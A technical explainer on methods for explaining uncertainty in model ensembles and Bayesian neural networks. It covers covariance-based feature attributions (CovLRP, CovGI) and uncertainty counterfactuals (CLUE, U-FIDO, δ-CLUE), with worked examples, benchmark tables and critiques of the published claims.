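| 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Their covariance matrix is:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 8/3 | −4/3 |
| x₂ | −4/3 | 2/3 |

The four entries add up to the variance of 2/3. The diagonal entries show that the models disagree about each feature's contribution, and more about x₁'s than x₂'s. The negative entries show that these disagreements partly cancel, because a model that gives x₁ a large contribution gives x₂ a small one.

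Users often want one score per feature, and Bley and colleagues offer two ways to get it. The diagonal summary keeps only the diagonal entries, here 8/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂. The marginal summary adds up each row, which splits each pair's entries equally between its two features, and gives 4/3 for x₁ and −2/3 for x₂.

x₂ is a source of uncertainty in the diagonal summary but reduces uncertainty in the marginal summary. The diagonal score is the variance of the feature's own contribution, so it can never be negative. It is positive for x₂, whose contribution ranges from 1 to 3. The marginal score is the covariance between the feature's contribution and the whole prediction. It is negative for x₂ because the contribution of x₂ falls from 3 to 1 as the prediction rises from 5 to 7, which brings the predictions closer together.

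The marginal scores match those from integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline, because all three methods split the interaction equally here. The new information is in the full matrix, which the marginal scores summarise.

The diagonal summary can give features positive scores even when the models agree. At the training point (2, 2), all three models predict 8 and the variance is zero, yet both diagonal scores are 8/3. The summary omits the off-diagonal entries of −8/3 that cancel them. This is likely to happen whenever features are strongly correlated in the training data, because the models can assign different contributions to the features and still make the same prediction. A user should therefore check the variance before the diagonal scores.

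### Conditions for the theoretical guarantees

Bley and colleagues prove three main properties, each with its own condition.

The first is conservation, which means that the entries of the matrix add up to the variance if each model's feature contributions add up to its prediction. A constant that differs between models breaks that condition. Suppose we add 1 to model 1 and subtract 1 from model 3. All three then predict 6 at (2, 1) and the variance is zero, but the feature contributions haven't changed, so the matrix still adds up to 2/3. Treating the constant as an extra feature with its own row and column would restore the correct total.

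The second is preservation of irrelevance. If every model ignores a feature and the explanation method gives it zero each time, its row and column in the matrix are zero. The formula also gives zero to any feature that makes the same contribution in every model, even if that contribution is large.

The third concerns ensembles of piecewise linear models, such as networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The explanation method must be Gradient × Input, which multiplies the slope of the prediction with respect to each feature by the feature's value. Each entry of the matrix is then

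Cᵢⱼ = ½ × (∂²s²/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ) × xᵢxⱼ

The second derivatives of the variance form its Hessian matrix, which describes how the variance curves around the input. In the running example, they are 4/3 for each feature and −4/3 for the pair. Halving them and multiplying by x₁² = 4, x₂² = 1 and x₁x₂ = 2 respectively gives 8/3, 2/3 and −4/3, as before. This link between the matrix and the shape of the variance function holds only within the linear region that contains the input.

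### Which explanation methods qualify

Any method that scores features can supply the contributions, but not every method satisfies the condition for conservation. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that Gradient × Input scores add up to the prediction in a ReLU network without biases, the constants that most networks add at each unit. In a network with biases, they generally don't. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) lists Gradient × Input as failing the condition and a variant for networks without biases as meeting it.

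Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP passes the prediction back one layer at a time, and each neuron divides the amount it receives among the neurons below it in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron receives 4 and its two inputs contributed 6 and −2, it passes 6 and −2 back to them.

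Bley and colleagues use a version called LRP-γ, which multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ before dividing. With γ = 0.2, the same inputs receive about 5.5 and −1.5. The scores still add up to 4 but are less extreme, which makes the explanations more stable.

LRP aims to keep the total the same in every layer, but biases can interfere here too. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that they can absorb part of the total in a common version of LRP. The LRP-γ formula of Bley and colleagues also includes the bias, so the inputs may receive less than the full prediction. Eberle and colleagues prove conservation for their similarity method only for ReLU networks without biases. In a practical network, the entries of the matrix may therefore not sum to the variance, and users should compare the two.

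Biases cause no problems for integrated gradients and exact Shapley values, but these methods explain each prediction relative to a baseline. The matrix total therefore equals the variance only if the models agree at the baseline, or if their disagreement there happens not to affect the total. With (0, 1) as the baseline in the running example, x₁ contributes 2, 4 and 6 in the three models and x₂ contributes nothing, so the matrix adds up to 8/3, four times the actual variance.

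Because random sampling adds its own variation, Schiller and colleagues rule out sampled Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions for randomly altered inputs. Using the same samples for every ensemble member should mostly solve this problem for Shapley values.

Even a method that qualifies gives results that depend on which point counts as zero for the features. Subtracting the training average of (2, 2) from the input (2, 1) gives (0, −1). The contribution of x₁ is then zero in every model, and both summaries give the whole variance of 2/3 to x₂. The summaries conflicted earlier because we measured the features from zero. Centring the data, as Bley and colleagues did in their main tests, makes the average case the point of comparison.

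### The feature-flipping benchmark

Bley and colleagues call their method CovLRP when it computes the contributions with LRP and CovGI when it uses Gradient × Input. They tested both on seven regression datasets: temperature forecasts, Californian house prices, French electricity prices, a simulated robot arm, bicycle hire in Seoul, wine quality and the release years of songs. For every dataset, they trained a deep ensemble of ten networks, each with three hidden layers. They repeated the test with Monte Carlo dropout, using ten random versions of one network.

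Their test, feature flipping, removes features one at a time, starting with the highest score, and records how the variance changes. They replaced the removed features with values drawn to fit the remaining ones. If the scores are good, the variance should fall quickly, making the area under the variance curve small. They averaged this area over the 100 test examples with the highest uncertainty in each dataset. The table shows the averages over all seven datasets, and lower is better.

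| Method | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, marginal | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| CovGI, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| CovGI, marginal | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| LRP on the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Gradient × Input on the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Integrated gradients on the variance | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 | 0.438 |
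| Sensitivity analysis | 0.482 | 0.510 |

CovLRP with the diagonal summary had the best average for both kinds of ensemble, and for each kind it was first or joint first on six of the seven datasets. Sampled Shapley values did better on the robot arm data with deep ensembles (0.357 against 0.375), and CovGI's diagonal summary did slightly better on the Seoul data with dropout. Bley and colleagues' claim that their method systematically outperforms the others is therefore a little too strong.

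Without the covariance step, LRP can attribute variance to features about which the models agree. To apply plain LRP directly to the variance, Bley and colleagues gave each model its squared distance from the average prediction and passed that amount back to the features. Each feature's share depends on how much it contributed to the model's prediction, whether or not the models disagree about it. Suppose all three models in the running example also included the term 10x₃, with x₃ = 1. Although the models agree completely about x₃, plain LRP would assign it about 63 per cent of the variance, while the covariance method would assign it zero.

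On average, however, the diagonal summary of CovLRP improved only modestly on plain LRP, reducing the area by about 7 per cent for deep ensembles and 11 per cent for dropout. With deep ensembles, the choice between LRP and Gradient × Input mattered at least as much, and plain LRP did slightly better than CovGI's diagonal summary. Eberle and colleagues' explanation is that slopes become noisier as networks get deeper and Gradient × Input inherits this noise.

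Surprisingly, the diagonal summary did better than the marginal one, even though it leaves out all the interactions. Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions are hard to assign to single features and hold only near the original input, which feature flipping soon moves away from. This is plausible, but it also means the benchmark gives little direct support for the pairwise part of the explanation, and no result in the table measures whether the method identified the right pairs.

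CovGI's marginal summary and plain Gradient × Input nearly tie because they are almost the same calculation. In a ReLU ensemble without biases, the marginal scores are exactly half the scores from applying Gradient × Input to the variance, so both methods rank features in the same order. The difference between 0.343 and 0.338 must come from the biases. A user who wants only marginal scores from Gradient × Input therefore gains little from calculating the covariance.

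### Hats and glasses missing from the training data

Bley and colleagues also used the method to look for gaps in training data. They trained ensembles of five image networks to classify celebrity photographs as male or female. They removed every photograph with glasses from one ensemble's training set and every photograph with a hat from another's. They then continued training a copy of each ensemble on the photographs they had left out.

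For each missing item, they selected the 100 test photographs containing it whose uncertainty fell most after the extra training. CovLRP's diagonal summary highlighted the glasses or the hat as a main source of the original ensemble's uncertainty. After the extra training, the scores in those regions fell, accounting for most of the overall reduction. Accuracy rose from 97.9 to 98.2 per cent for glasses and from 98.0 to 98.3 per cent for hats.

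This is a useful check because the researchers knew what was missing, and the explanations pointed to it. It is weaker evidence that explanations can guide data collection. Bley and colleagues chose the new photographs because they had removed them earlier, so the extra training would have raised accuracy by the same amount without the explanations. A stronger experiment would ask someone who did not know about the gap to choose new photographs from the heatmaps, then compare the result with adding the same number at random. Selecting the photographs with the largest fall in uncertainty also favours cases where the missing item was the problem.

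### Electricity prices during a storm

The second showcase uses the pairs of features. Bley and colleagues trained ten networks on German data from 2019 to predict the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices. The inputs were past prices, renewable production and electricity demand, with forecasts for the last two. They added up the variances for all 24 hours to get a single uncertainty estimate, and the corresponding covariance matrices add up in the same way.

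LRP gives no score to a feature whose value is zero, which would hide any effect of average values in centred data. They therefore replaced each value x with four inputs, 1 − x, 1 + x, 2 − x and 2 + x, so that at least one is nonzero whatever the value of x.

They then examined 9 to 11 February 2020, when a storm produced exceptionally high wind power. Negative past prices, high renewable production and low demand all contributed to the networks' disagreement. Around midnight, high production and low demand also had a strong positive interaction. This suggested that the important quantity was residual demand (demand minus renewable production). When residual demand is low, fossil-fuel plants have to reduce their output, and some operators sell below cost because reducing output is expensive. Prices then become harder to predict from supply and demand.

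Bley and colleagues checked this idea across all of February and found that the networks tended to disagree more when residual demand was lower. The method helped here because separate scores for production and demand would not have shown that their combination mattered. The economic interpretation needs more evidence because the variance, which Bley and colleagues used to model price volatility, measures disagreement between networks. Such extreme conditions may have been rare in the 2019 training data, which would also make the networks disagree. Comparing the variance with actual price swings, or adding more stormy days to the training data, could help separate the two explanations.

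### What the covariance leaves out

The method explains only variance across members. If all ten networks predict the same price and all estimate high noise, the entries of their covariance matrix sum to zero. Bley and colleagues leave models that output their own uncertainty to future work. For classifiers, Schiller and colleagues apply the method to the variance of the predicted class's probability, which can rank cases differently from entropy.

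The explanation also depends on how different the members are, which is partly a design choice. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) studies ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their final layers. In a test with handwritten digits, members whose weights were constrained to differ still made practically the same predictions. Penalising similar predictions instead raised the variance about sixfold without reducing accuracy. It also raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar digits from 0.888 to 0.944. Two equally accurate ensembles can have very different amounts of disagreement to explain, and a small score may only mean that the members are too alike.

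The full matrix is rarely practical to show. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 2.5 billion entries, and even for the electricity data, Bley and colleagues showed only interactions between values at the same hour, grouped into six-hour periods. A heatmap of diagonal scores is readable, but it can look the same for ensembles whose predictions vary by very different amounts. If the contributions of x₂ in the running example were 1, 2 and 3 instead of 3, 2 and 1, the diagonal scores would still be 8/3 and 2/3, but the predictions would be 3, 6 and 9, and their variance would be 6 instead of 2/3. Showing the total variance and the few largest interactions beside the heatmap would reveal the difference.

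## Finding a similar input on which the model is more certain

A covariance matrix can show that high wind production and low demand together make an ensemble's models disagree. An uncertainty counterfactual shows how far either would have to change before the models agreed, which the matrix can't show. Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), which Antorán and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021, looks for a small, realistic change to the input that makes the model more certain.

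### Weighing certainty against distance

A search that minimised uncertainty alone could turn an uncertain loan application into any application the model is certain about, including one from a completely different kind of applicant. CLUE therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the original input. The running example shows the effect of this penalty but leaves out the generative model that CLUE normally uses.

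At (2, 1), the two features differ by 1 and the variance is 2/3. Lowering x₁ or raising x₂ by a total of m reduces the difference to 1 − m. If each unit of change costs λ, the quantity to minimise is

(2/3)(1 − m)² + λm

The objective's slope with respect to m is zero when 1 − m = 3λ/4. With λ = 0.4, the best move is m = 0.7, which leaves a variance of 0.06. Moving the remaining 0.3 would remove that variance but add 0.12 to the penalty for distance.

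| Penalty λ | Best total change | Variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.004 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 4/3 or more | 0 | 2/3 |

At a penalty of 4/3, even the first small step increases the penalty term by as much as it reduces the uncertainty, so the search returns the original input. A user could wrongly conclude that there is no nearby input on which the model is more certain, when the actual reason is that the penalty is too high.

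With λ = 0.4, the inputs (1.3, 1), (2, 1.7) and (1.65, 1.35) are equally good, because each involves a total change of 0.7. Antorán and colleagues add up the absolute changes to encourage explanations that alter few features, but here changing one feature is no better than changing both.

The uncertainty measure also affects the answer. For regression, Antorán and colleagues use the standard deviation, which in this example is about 0.82 times the difference between the features. Each unit of movement that narrows this difference therefore reduces the standard deviation by the same amount. As a result, the search removes all the disagreement if the penalty is below 0.82 and leaves the input unchanged if it is above.

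### Why following the slopes produces noise

The obvious way to search is to compute the slope of the uncertainty with respect to each feature, as in sensitivity analysis, and move the features in the direction that lowers the uncertainty. This works in the running example, which has two features and a simple formula, but fails on images.

Antorán Cabiscol (2019) took one such step from an ambiguous handwritten digit in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, the master's thesis in which he first developed CLUE. The aleatoric entropy fell from 0.856 to 0.125, but the new image was the same digit covered in faint noise. Antorán and colleagues note that such steps also alter pixels that are always black in the data.

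The noise arises because small effects add up. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If the entropy had a slope of 0.01 for each pixel, changing every pixel by 0.1 in the right direction would lower it by about 0.78. No single change would be visible, and together they wouldn't form a stroke. Training also does little to constrain how the network responds to pixels that never vary. Attackers use the same weakness to make adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that cause a network to give a confident wrong answer. The altered digit shows that the network is fragile, but not which part of the handwriting made it uncertain.

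### How CLUE searches

CLUE searches among the codes of a variational autoencoder, the kind of generative model that Perez and colleagues also used to generate baselines. A small change to a code can reshape a whole stroke, and the decoder has learned to produce images that resemble the training data. The L in CLUE stands for "latent", because the space of possible codes is called the latent space.

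Let x₀ be the original input, z a code, ψ the decoder, u the uncertainty and f the model's prediction. The search minimises

L(z) = u(ψ(z)) + λₓ Σⱼ |ψⱼ(z) − x₀ⱼ| + λ_y d(f(ψ(z)), f(x₀))

The first term is the uncertainty of the decoded input, and the second is its distance from the original. The third penalises a change in the prediction, with d measured by squared error for regression and cross-entropy for classification. The algorithm has five steps:

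1. Encode the original input and use the result as the first code.
2. Decode the current code into an input.
3. Run the model on that input to get its uncertainty, and add the penalties.
4. Compute the slope of the total with respect to the code, working backwards through the model and the decoder, and adjust the code to lower the total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search stops, then decode the final code.

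Antorán and colleagues adjust the code with Adam, a standard optimiser, for three to 35 rounds. They stop early if the total falls by less than 1 per cent of its starting value in each of three consecutive rounds. Their Bayesian networks used 100 stored sets of weights for tabular data and 300 for MNIST, so one explanation takes up to 3,500 runs of a network for tabular data and up to 10,500 for MNIST, each with a backward pass.

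The stopping rule does not check whether the model is certain about the final input. Antorán and colleagues report rare cases in which the uncertainty hardly fell, which they attribute to an unlucky starting code. *LeapFactual*, a 2025 paper on visual counterfactuals, warns that optimisation-based methods, which include this search, can also stall when gradients shrink on their way back through the classifier or the generative model. Users should therefore report the uncertainty before and after the search.

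#### The starting code and the penalties

Starting the search from the encoded input keeps the counterfactual close to the original. When Antorán and colleagues started from a code of all zeros instead, the digits needed larger changes for a similar reduction in uncertainty. The difference was slight on the credit data and absent on the three datasets with fewer features. However, when the search starts near the original, the distance penalty may keep it from reaching a better counterfactual further away. Adding random noise to the starting code produces alternatives, although *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) calls this an incomplete way to obtain several explanations.

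Antorán and colleagues choose λₓ separately for each dataset so that uncertainty and distance have similar weight. They first rescale continuous features to have a standard deviation of 1. Changing a category, such as sex, then adds as much distance as moving a continuous feature by two standard deviations. This equivalence follows from how they encode categories, and a lender might well prefer a different one.

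Antorán and colleagues set λ_y to zero in their main experiments, so the counterfactual can belong to a different class. An image halfway between a 7 and a 9 may become a clear 7 whether or not the writer meant one. Raising λ_y makes such switches rarer but usually removes less uncertainty. On MNIST, a value of about 0.7 gave counterfactuals whose predicted classes matched the true labels more often than the original predictions did. This didn't happen on the other datasets, so the counterfactual's class can't be relied on to correct the original prediction.

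### Showing the change to a user

The decoder rarely reproduces an input exactly, so almost every feature of a counterfactual differs a little from the original. For tabular data, Antorán and colleagues convert each value to its percentile in the training data and show a continuous feature only if it moved by at least 15 percentile points. They show all changes to categorical features. For images, they square each pixel's change and keep its sign, so a change of 0.5 appears as 0.25 and a change of 0.1 as 0.01.

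The thesis by Antorán Cabiscol contains an example from records of credit card clients. The model gave this client a 14 per cent probability of default, and the counterfactual has a probability of 6 per cent:

| Feature | Original (percentile) | Counterfactual (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male | Female |
| Delay of payment 4, in months | 1.00 (62) | 0.92 (36) |
| Delay of payment 5, in months | 1.00 (62) | 0.82 (35) |
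| Delay of payment 6, in months | 1.00 (62) | 0.77 (35) |
| Amount of payment 2 | $1,065 (30) | $2,666 (58) |

The first delay shrinks by about two days but moves by 26 percentile points, presumably because many clients have a delay of exactly one month and any smaller value ranks below all of them. The percentile rule can therefore make a trivial change look important. In summarizing the example, Antorán Cabiscol mentions the shorter delays and the larger payment but not the change of gender, which a lender would want to know about. The table doesn't show whether that change was necessary, because the search returns all the changes together.

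Unlike a feature attribution, a counterfactual can show that something is missing, such as a stroke that would complete a digit. Antorán and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer CLUE to SHAP and LIME, which they consider hard to adapt to uncertainty. Watson and colleagues have since adapted Shapley values to uncertainty, but these attributions still cannot show a missing stroke.

### A test with known uncertainty

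A lower uncertainty estimate doesn't prove that a counterfactual is a good explanation, because noise can lower the estimate too. One would have to know how uncertain the label of the new input really is, and real datasets contain no labels for invented inputs. Antorán and colleagues solved this by using a second generative model as the source of the data:

1. They trained this model on a real dataset, including the labels, and from then on treated it as the truth.
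2. They drew artificial examples from it and used them to train a Bayesian network and CLUE's autoencoder.
3. They drew further examples and generated counterfactuals for the uncertain ones.
4. They used the truth model to compute how uncertain the label of each counterfactual really was and how plausible the counterfactual was.

The truth model is an autoencoder that can predict any of its variables from the others, so it gives the probability of each label for any input. Because ordinary autoencoders often generate malformed digits, Antorán and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the codes of the first, and this produced cleaner samples.

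For aleatoric uncertainty, they measured the fall in the true label uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is a property of the network and has no true value, so they measured the fall in the network's prediction error instead. This substitute is imperfect for classification, because the error also falls when the label itself becomes less uncertain. Suppose the most likely label has a true probability of 0.6 at the original input and 0.95 at the counterfactual, and the network predicts both values exactly, with no epistemic uncertainty. Its error, the negative logarithm of the probability, still falls from 0.51 to 0.05.

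#### The two rival methods

The first competing method, local sensitivity, moves the input a single step down the gradient of the uncertainty. The second, U-FIDO, adapts FIDO, a method for explaining image classifications. U-FIDO learns a probability of keeping each feature and replaces the features it drops with values that a generative model predicts from the kept ones. It looks for a mask (a choice of which features to keep) that gives low uncertainty, with a penalty to control the size of the mask.

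In the running example, U-FIDO could keep x₂ = 1 and replace x₁ with 1, since x₁ is always 1 when x₂ is 1 in the training data. It could also keep x₁ = 2 and replace x₂ with 2. Either result is a training point with no variance. U-FIDO cannot return a partial move such as (1.3, 1), because it gives each feature either its original value or its expected one. But it leaves the features it keeps unchanged, which CLUE usually cannot do.

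### Results by dataset

The five datasets were LSAT (law students' academic results, 4 features), COMPAS (reoffending, 7), Wine (quality ratings, 11), Credit (card defaults, 23) and MNIST. For each method, Antorán and colleagues varied the setting that controls the size of the change. They then scored the best compromise between removing uncertainty and staying close to the original, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In a second comparison, they replaced distance from the original with the loss of plausibility under the truth model.

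| Dataset and uncertainty | Distance: local sensitivity | Distance: CLUE | Distance: U-FIDO | Plausibility: local sensitivity | Plausibility: CLUE | Plausibility: U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, epistemic | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| LSAT, aleatoric | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| COMPAS, epistemic | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| COMPAS, aleatoric | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
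| Wine, epistemic | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Wine, aleatoric | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Credit, epistemic | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Credit, aleatoric | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| MNIST, epistemic | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| MNIST, aleatoric | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Antorán and colleagues write that CLUE was best in eight of the ten plausibility comparisons, but in their figures it was ahead in six, tied in one and behind in three. In the distance comparisons, it was ahead in four, tied in one and behind in five.

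On the epistemic part of COMPAS, none of the three methods did better than a method that left every input unchanged, so the ties there don't show that any of them succeeded. Leaving every input unchanged would give a score of 0.71, losing no points for distance or plausibility but all the points for uncertainty. Local sensitivity did little or no better than this baseline on epistemic uncertainty for any dataset.

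CLUE's advantage is clearest on MNIST, where it did best in all four comparisons. U-FIDO did better in all four on LSAT, which has only four features. Antorán and colleagues suggest that masks work well for a few features but become unstable with many, while a search among codes works better on complex data. They say local sensitivity did well on COMPAS because two features are enough for accurate predictions there.

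A method can do well on one of the two comparisons and less well on the other. For epistemic uncertainty on Credit, CLUE had a perfect score for plausibility but only 0.52 for distance. It could evidently find typical inputs on which the model was certain, but only by moving quite far from the original client.

Since the truth model is an autoencoder, the test may favour methods that use one. Antorán and colleagues reply that U-FIDO would have the same advantage. That is a fair answer for the comparison with U-FIDO, but not for the one with local sensitivity, which doesn't use an autoencoder. They also repeated the test on real data, measuring the network's own uncertainty and the distance to the nearest training example. On MNIST, a step along the slopes lowered the entropy by 0.60, almost as much as CLUE's 0.63, but ended 58 per cent further from the training data, which is consistent with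 the noisy images.

CLUE's results were less favourable on two other real datasets, Credit and COMPAS. On Credit, the step along the slopes removed more entropy on average (0.22 against 0.15) and ended closer to a training example (0.77 against 1.03), although CLUE had the better average ratio of the two measures. On COMPAS, where every case started with entropy above 0.2, CLUE lowered it by only 0.014 on average, and most of its counterfactuals were about as uncertain as the originals.

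### What people learned from the counterfactuals

Antorán and colleagues also tested whether CLUE helps people predict when a model will be uncertain. In each question, participants saw two cases from LSAT or COMPAS, one labelled "uncertain" and one labelled "certain", and predicted whether the model would be certain about a third. The survey had four versions that differed only in the certain case, which was a CLUE counterfactual, a local sensitivity counterfactual, a real case chosen at random, or a real case that another person had picked for its similarity to the uncertain one.

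Ten graduate students in machine learning took each version, which had nine questions per dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last two columns separate the third cases by their true status.

| Source of the certain case | All 18 questions | Third case certain | Third case uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2 | 71.0 | 96.3 |
| Human choice | 62.2 | 38.0 | 92.5 |
| Random choice | 61.7 | 31.0 | 100.0 |
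| Local sensitivity | 52.8 | 20.9 | 92.5 |

The percentages imply that the third case was certain in ten of the 18 questions. Someone who answered "certain" every time would have scored 55.6 per cent, slightly more than the group with local sensitivity.

Almost all of CLUE's advantage comes from the certain cases. During preparation, a volunteer had matched every third case with a similar uncertain one, so participants had good reason to answer "uncertain" by default. With the other three kinds of example, they mostly answered "uncertain" and got fewer than 40% of the certain cases right. CLUE counterfactuals seem to have shown them which differences were large enough to matter.

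Antorán and colleagues compared the groups with significance tests and obtained p-values between 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ and 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. They acknowledge that the observations may depend on each other, which would violate the tests' assumptions, but consider the p-values low enough to be confident anyway. The 20-point lead is large and probably real for these questions, but each group had only ten people and everyone answered the same 18 questions. The study therefore provides less evidence about other cases or datasets than the p-values suggest.

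The task measured how well people could anticipate the model's uncertainty. The study did not test whether they would make better decisions with its predictions. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) reports a later study of a similar idea that also measured satisfaction and trust.

In a smaller experiment, Antorán and colleagues trained a network on only fours, sevens and nines, after removing 520 sevens that had a dash through the stem or closely resembled one that did. They did the same for fours with a closed top. The network became uncertain about both shapes. Five students who saw labelled examples correctly predicted its uncertainty for 67 per cent of new digits, while five others who also saw CLUE counterfactuals reached 88 per cent. The second group had more images to learn from, so a control group with extra ordinary digits would have made the comparison fairer.

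### When the autoencoder does the explaining

CLUE compares the original input with a decoded one, and decoding can change the input even without any search. A weak autoencoder turns an unusual digit into a typical one because its codes can't represent the unusual part. The typical digit is easier to classify, so the uncertainty falls. The difference image then highlights whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce, which may have little to do with the model's uncertainty.

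Antorán and colleagues tested autoencoders of different capacity. On MNIST, low-capacity ones removed much of the entropy just by reconstructing the images. As capacity increased, the reconstructions kept more of the original uncertainty, and the counterfactuals needed smaller changes to reach about the same final entropy. Datasets with more features needed longer codes, which ranged from 4 numbers for LSAT to 20 for MNIST in the main experiments.

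The running example shows an extreme case. As with Perez and colleagues' method, an autoencoder that has learned to produce only inputs with equal features would reconstruct (2, 1) as (1.5, 1.5), where the variance is already zero. CLUE would report that x₁ should fall by 0.5 and x₂ should rise by 0.5, even though this change comes entirely from the reconstruction and not from the search. A higher penalty wouldn't prevent the change, because no code decodes to (2, 1). Without the autoencoder, a penalty of 4/3 keeps the input where it is.

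A user can check how much of the fall in uncertainty comes from reconstruction by comparing the uncertainty of the original, its reconstruction and the counterfactual. If these are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, reconstruction accounts for 0.6 of the 0.7 fall and the search for only 0.1. Showing how the counterfactual differs from the reconstruction, instead of from the original, would also isolate the changes that the search made.

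The check is harder to interpret for an out-of-distribution input. CLUE is designed to replace such an input with the nearest realistic one, so uncertainty should fall sharply at reconstruction even with a good autoencoder. A sharp fall may mean that the model is uncertain because the input is unusual, or that the autoencoder is too weak to represent an ordinary variation. Testing the autoencoder on familiar, confidently classified inputs helps distinguish these explanations, since a good autoencoder should reproduce such inputs with little change. Antorán and colleagues recommend expressive autoencoders and note that unlabelled data can help train them.

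### Searching without an autoencoder

Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021) avoid the problem by leaving out the autoencoder. In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, they argue that generative models take extra engineering and may not suit complex datasets. Their method explains classifications rather than uncertainty, but it uses the classifier's own uncertainty to keep the counterfactuals realistic. They expect unrealistic inputs to have high epistemic uncertainty, so a search for low uncertainty should avoid them.

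Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, developed this approach further with ensembles of 20 networks. Their search raises the probability of a chosen class while lowering the epistemic uncertainty of the counterfactual and its surroundings. Once the probability passes 0.5, the search also lowers the aleatoric uncertainty. On nine tabular datasets, a version without a distance penalty often produced counterfactuals far from the original input and did poorly on plausibility. Adding the penalty improved both distance and plausibility, which supports combining uncertainty with distance, as CLUE does.

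In the same experiments, CLUE failed to find a counterfactual on some of the datasets. This is weak evidence of how well it explains uncertainty, because the task was to change the predicted class and CLUE has no target class. But Sokol and colleagues also warn that what an autoencoder learns as realistic data may be a poor match for the model being explained, and that criticism does apply to CLUE's intended use.

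Without the autoencoder, the search relies entirely on the model's epistemic uncertainty to reject unrealistic inputs. A Bayesian network can be confident about an image that resembles nothing in its training data, as the noisy digits show, and the linear ensemble has zero variance at (10, 10). A direct search is simpler and may be good enough for tables with a few continuous features and a well-tested ensemble. The evidence favours an autoencoder for images, provided that the user checks how much of the uncertainty disappears when the autoencoder reconstructs the input.

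## Producing several counterfactuals and choosing among them

CLUE returns one counterfactual, but an uncertain input usually has many. In the running example, the three models agree whenever the two features are equal. Starting from (2, 1), one can make them equal by lowering x₁ by 1, raising x₂ by 1 or splitting that change between the two. The total change is 1 in every case:

| Counterfactual | Change | Variance left | Average prediction |
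|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x₁ falls by 1 | 0 | 4 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | x₁ falls by 0.5 and x₂ rises by 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | x₂ rises by 1 | 0 | 8 |

A user who sees only (1, 1) will probably conclude that x₁ is too high, and one who sees only (2, 2) that x₂ is too low. The variance depends only on the difference between the two features, so neither alone is the cause. The model also makes different predictions for the two counterfactuals, although they require equally large changes to the input.

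Changing the distance measure can make one counterfactual the nearest, but that alone is not a reason to choose it. In straight-line distance, (1.5, 1.5) is the nearest, at 0.71 units compared with 1 for the other two, but only because this measure penalises one large change more than two small ones. Unless the user has a reason to prefer that measure, it is better to show several counterfactuals.

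### Searching within a fixed distance

Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *δ-CLUE*, keep CLUE's objective L but allow only codes within a distance δ of z₀, the code of the original input:

minimise L(z) subject to ‖z − z₀‖ ≤ δ

Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick a random direction from z₀ and a random distance of up to δ, and start the search there.
2. Follow the slopes of L, as CLUE does. If a step leaves the ball of radius δ, move the code back to the nearest point on its surface.
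3. Decode the final code and keep the result if its uncertainty is below a chosen threshold.
4. Repeat from other starting points.

We can apply this to the running example without an autoencoder, minimising only the variance. With δ = 1, a search that starts at (2, 1.4) ends at (1.7, 1.7), and one that starts at (1.4, 1) ends at (1.2, 1.2). With δ = 0.5, no point in the ball has equal features, so every search ends at about (1.65, 1.35) on the ball's surface, where the variance is still 0.06.

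Ley and colleagues tested the method on the eight MNIST digits their Bayesian network was most uncertain about, with radii δ from 0.5 to 3.5. Larger balls produced counterfactuals with lower uncertainty and from more classes, but further from the original image. In the smallest balls, almost all the counterfactuals lay on the surface, so δ largely determined how far the image changed. Adding CLUE's distance penalty, with a weight of about 0.03, produced counterfactuals that were much closer to the original but somewhat more uncertain.

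The main drawback is the number of searches needed. Ley and colleagues used 100 per digit, and a later analysis in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* suggests that even this can be too few. For one digit, the searches found good 7s and 9s, but the first good 2 appeared late and no 1s, 3s or 6s appeared. In that paper's timings, one CLUE search took 4.68 seconds, so 100 searches in a row would take nearly eight minutes.

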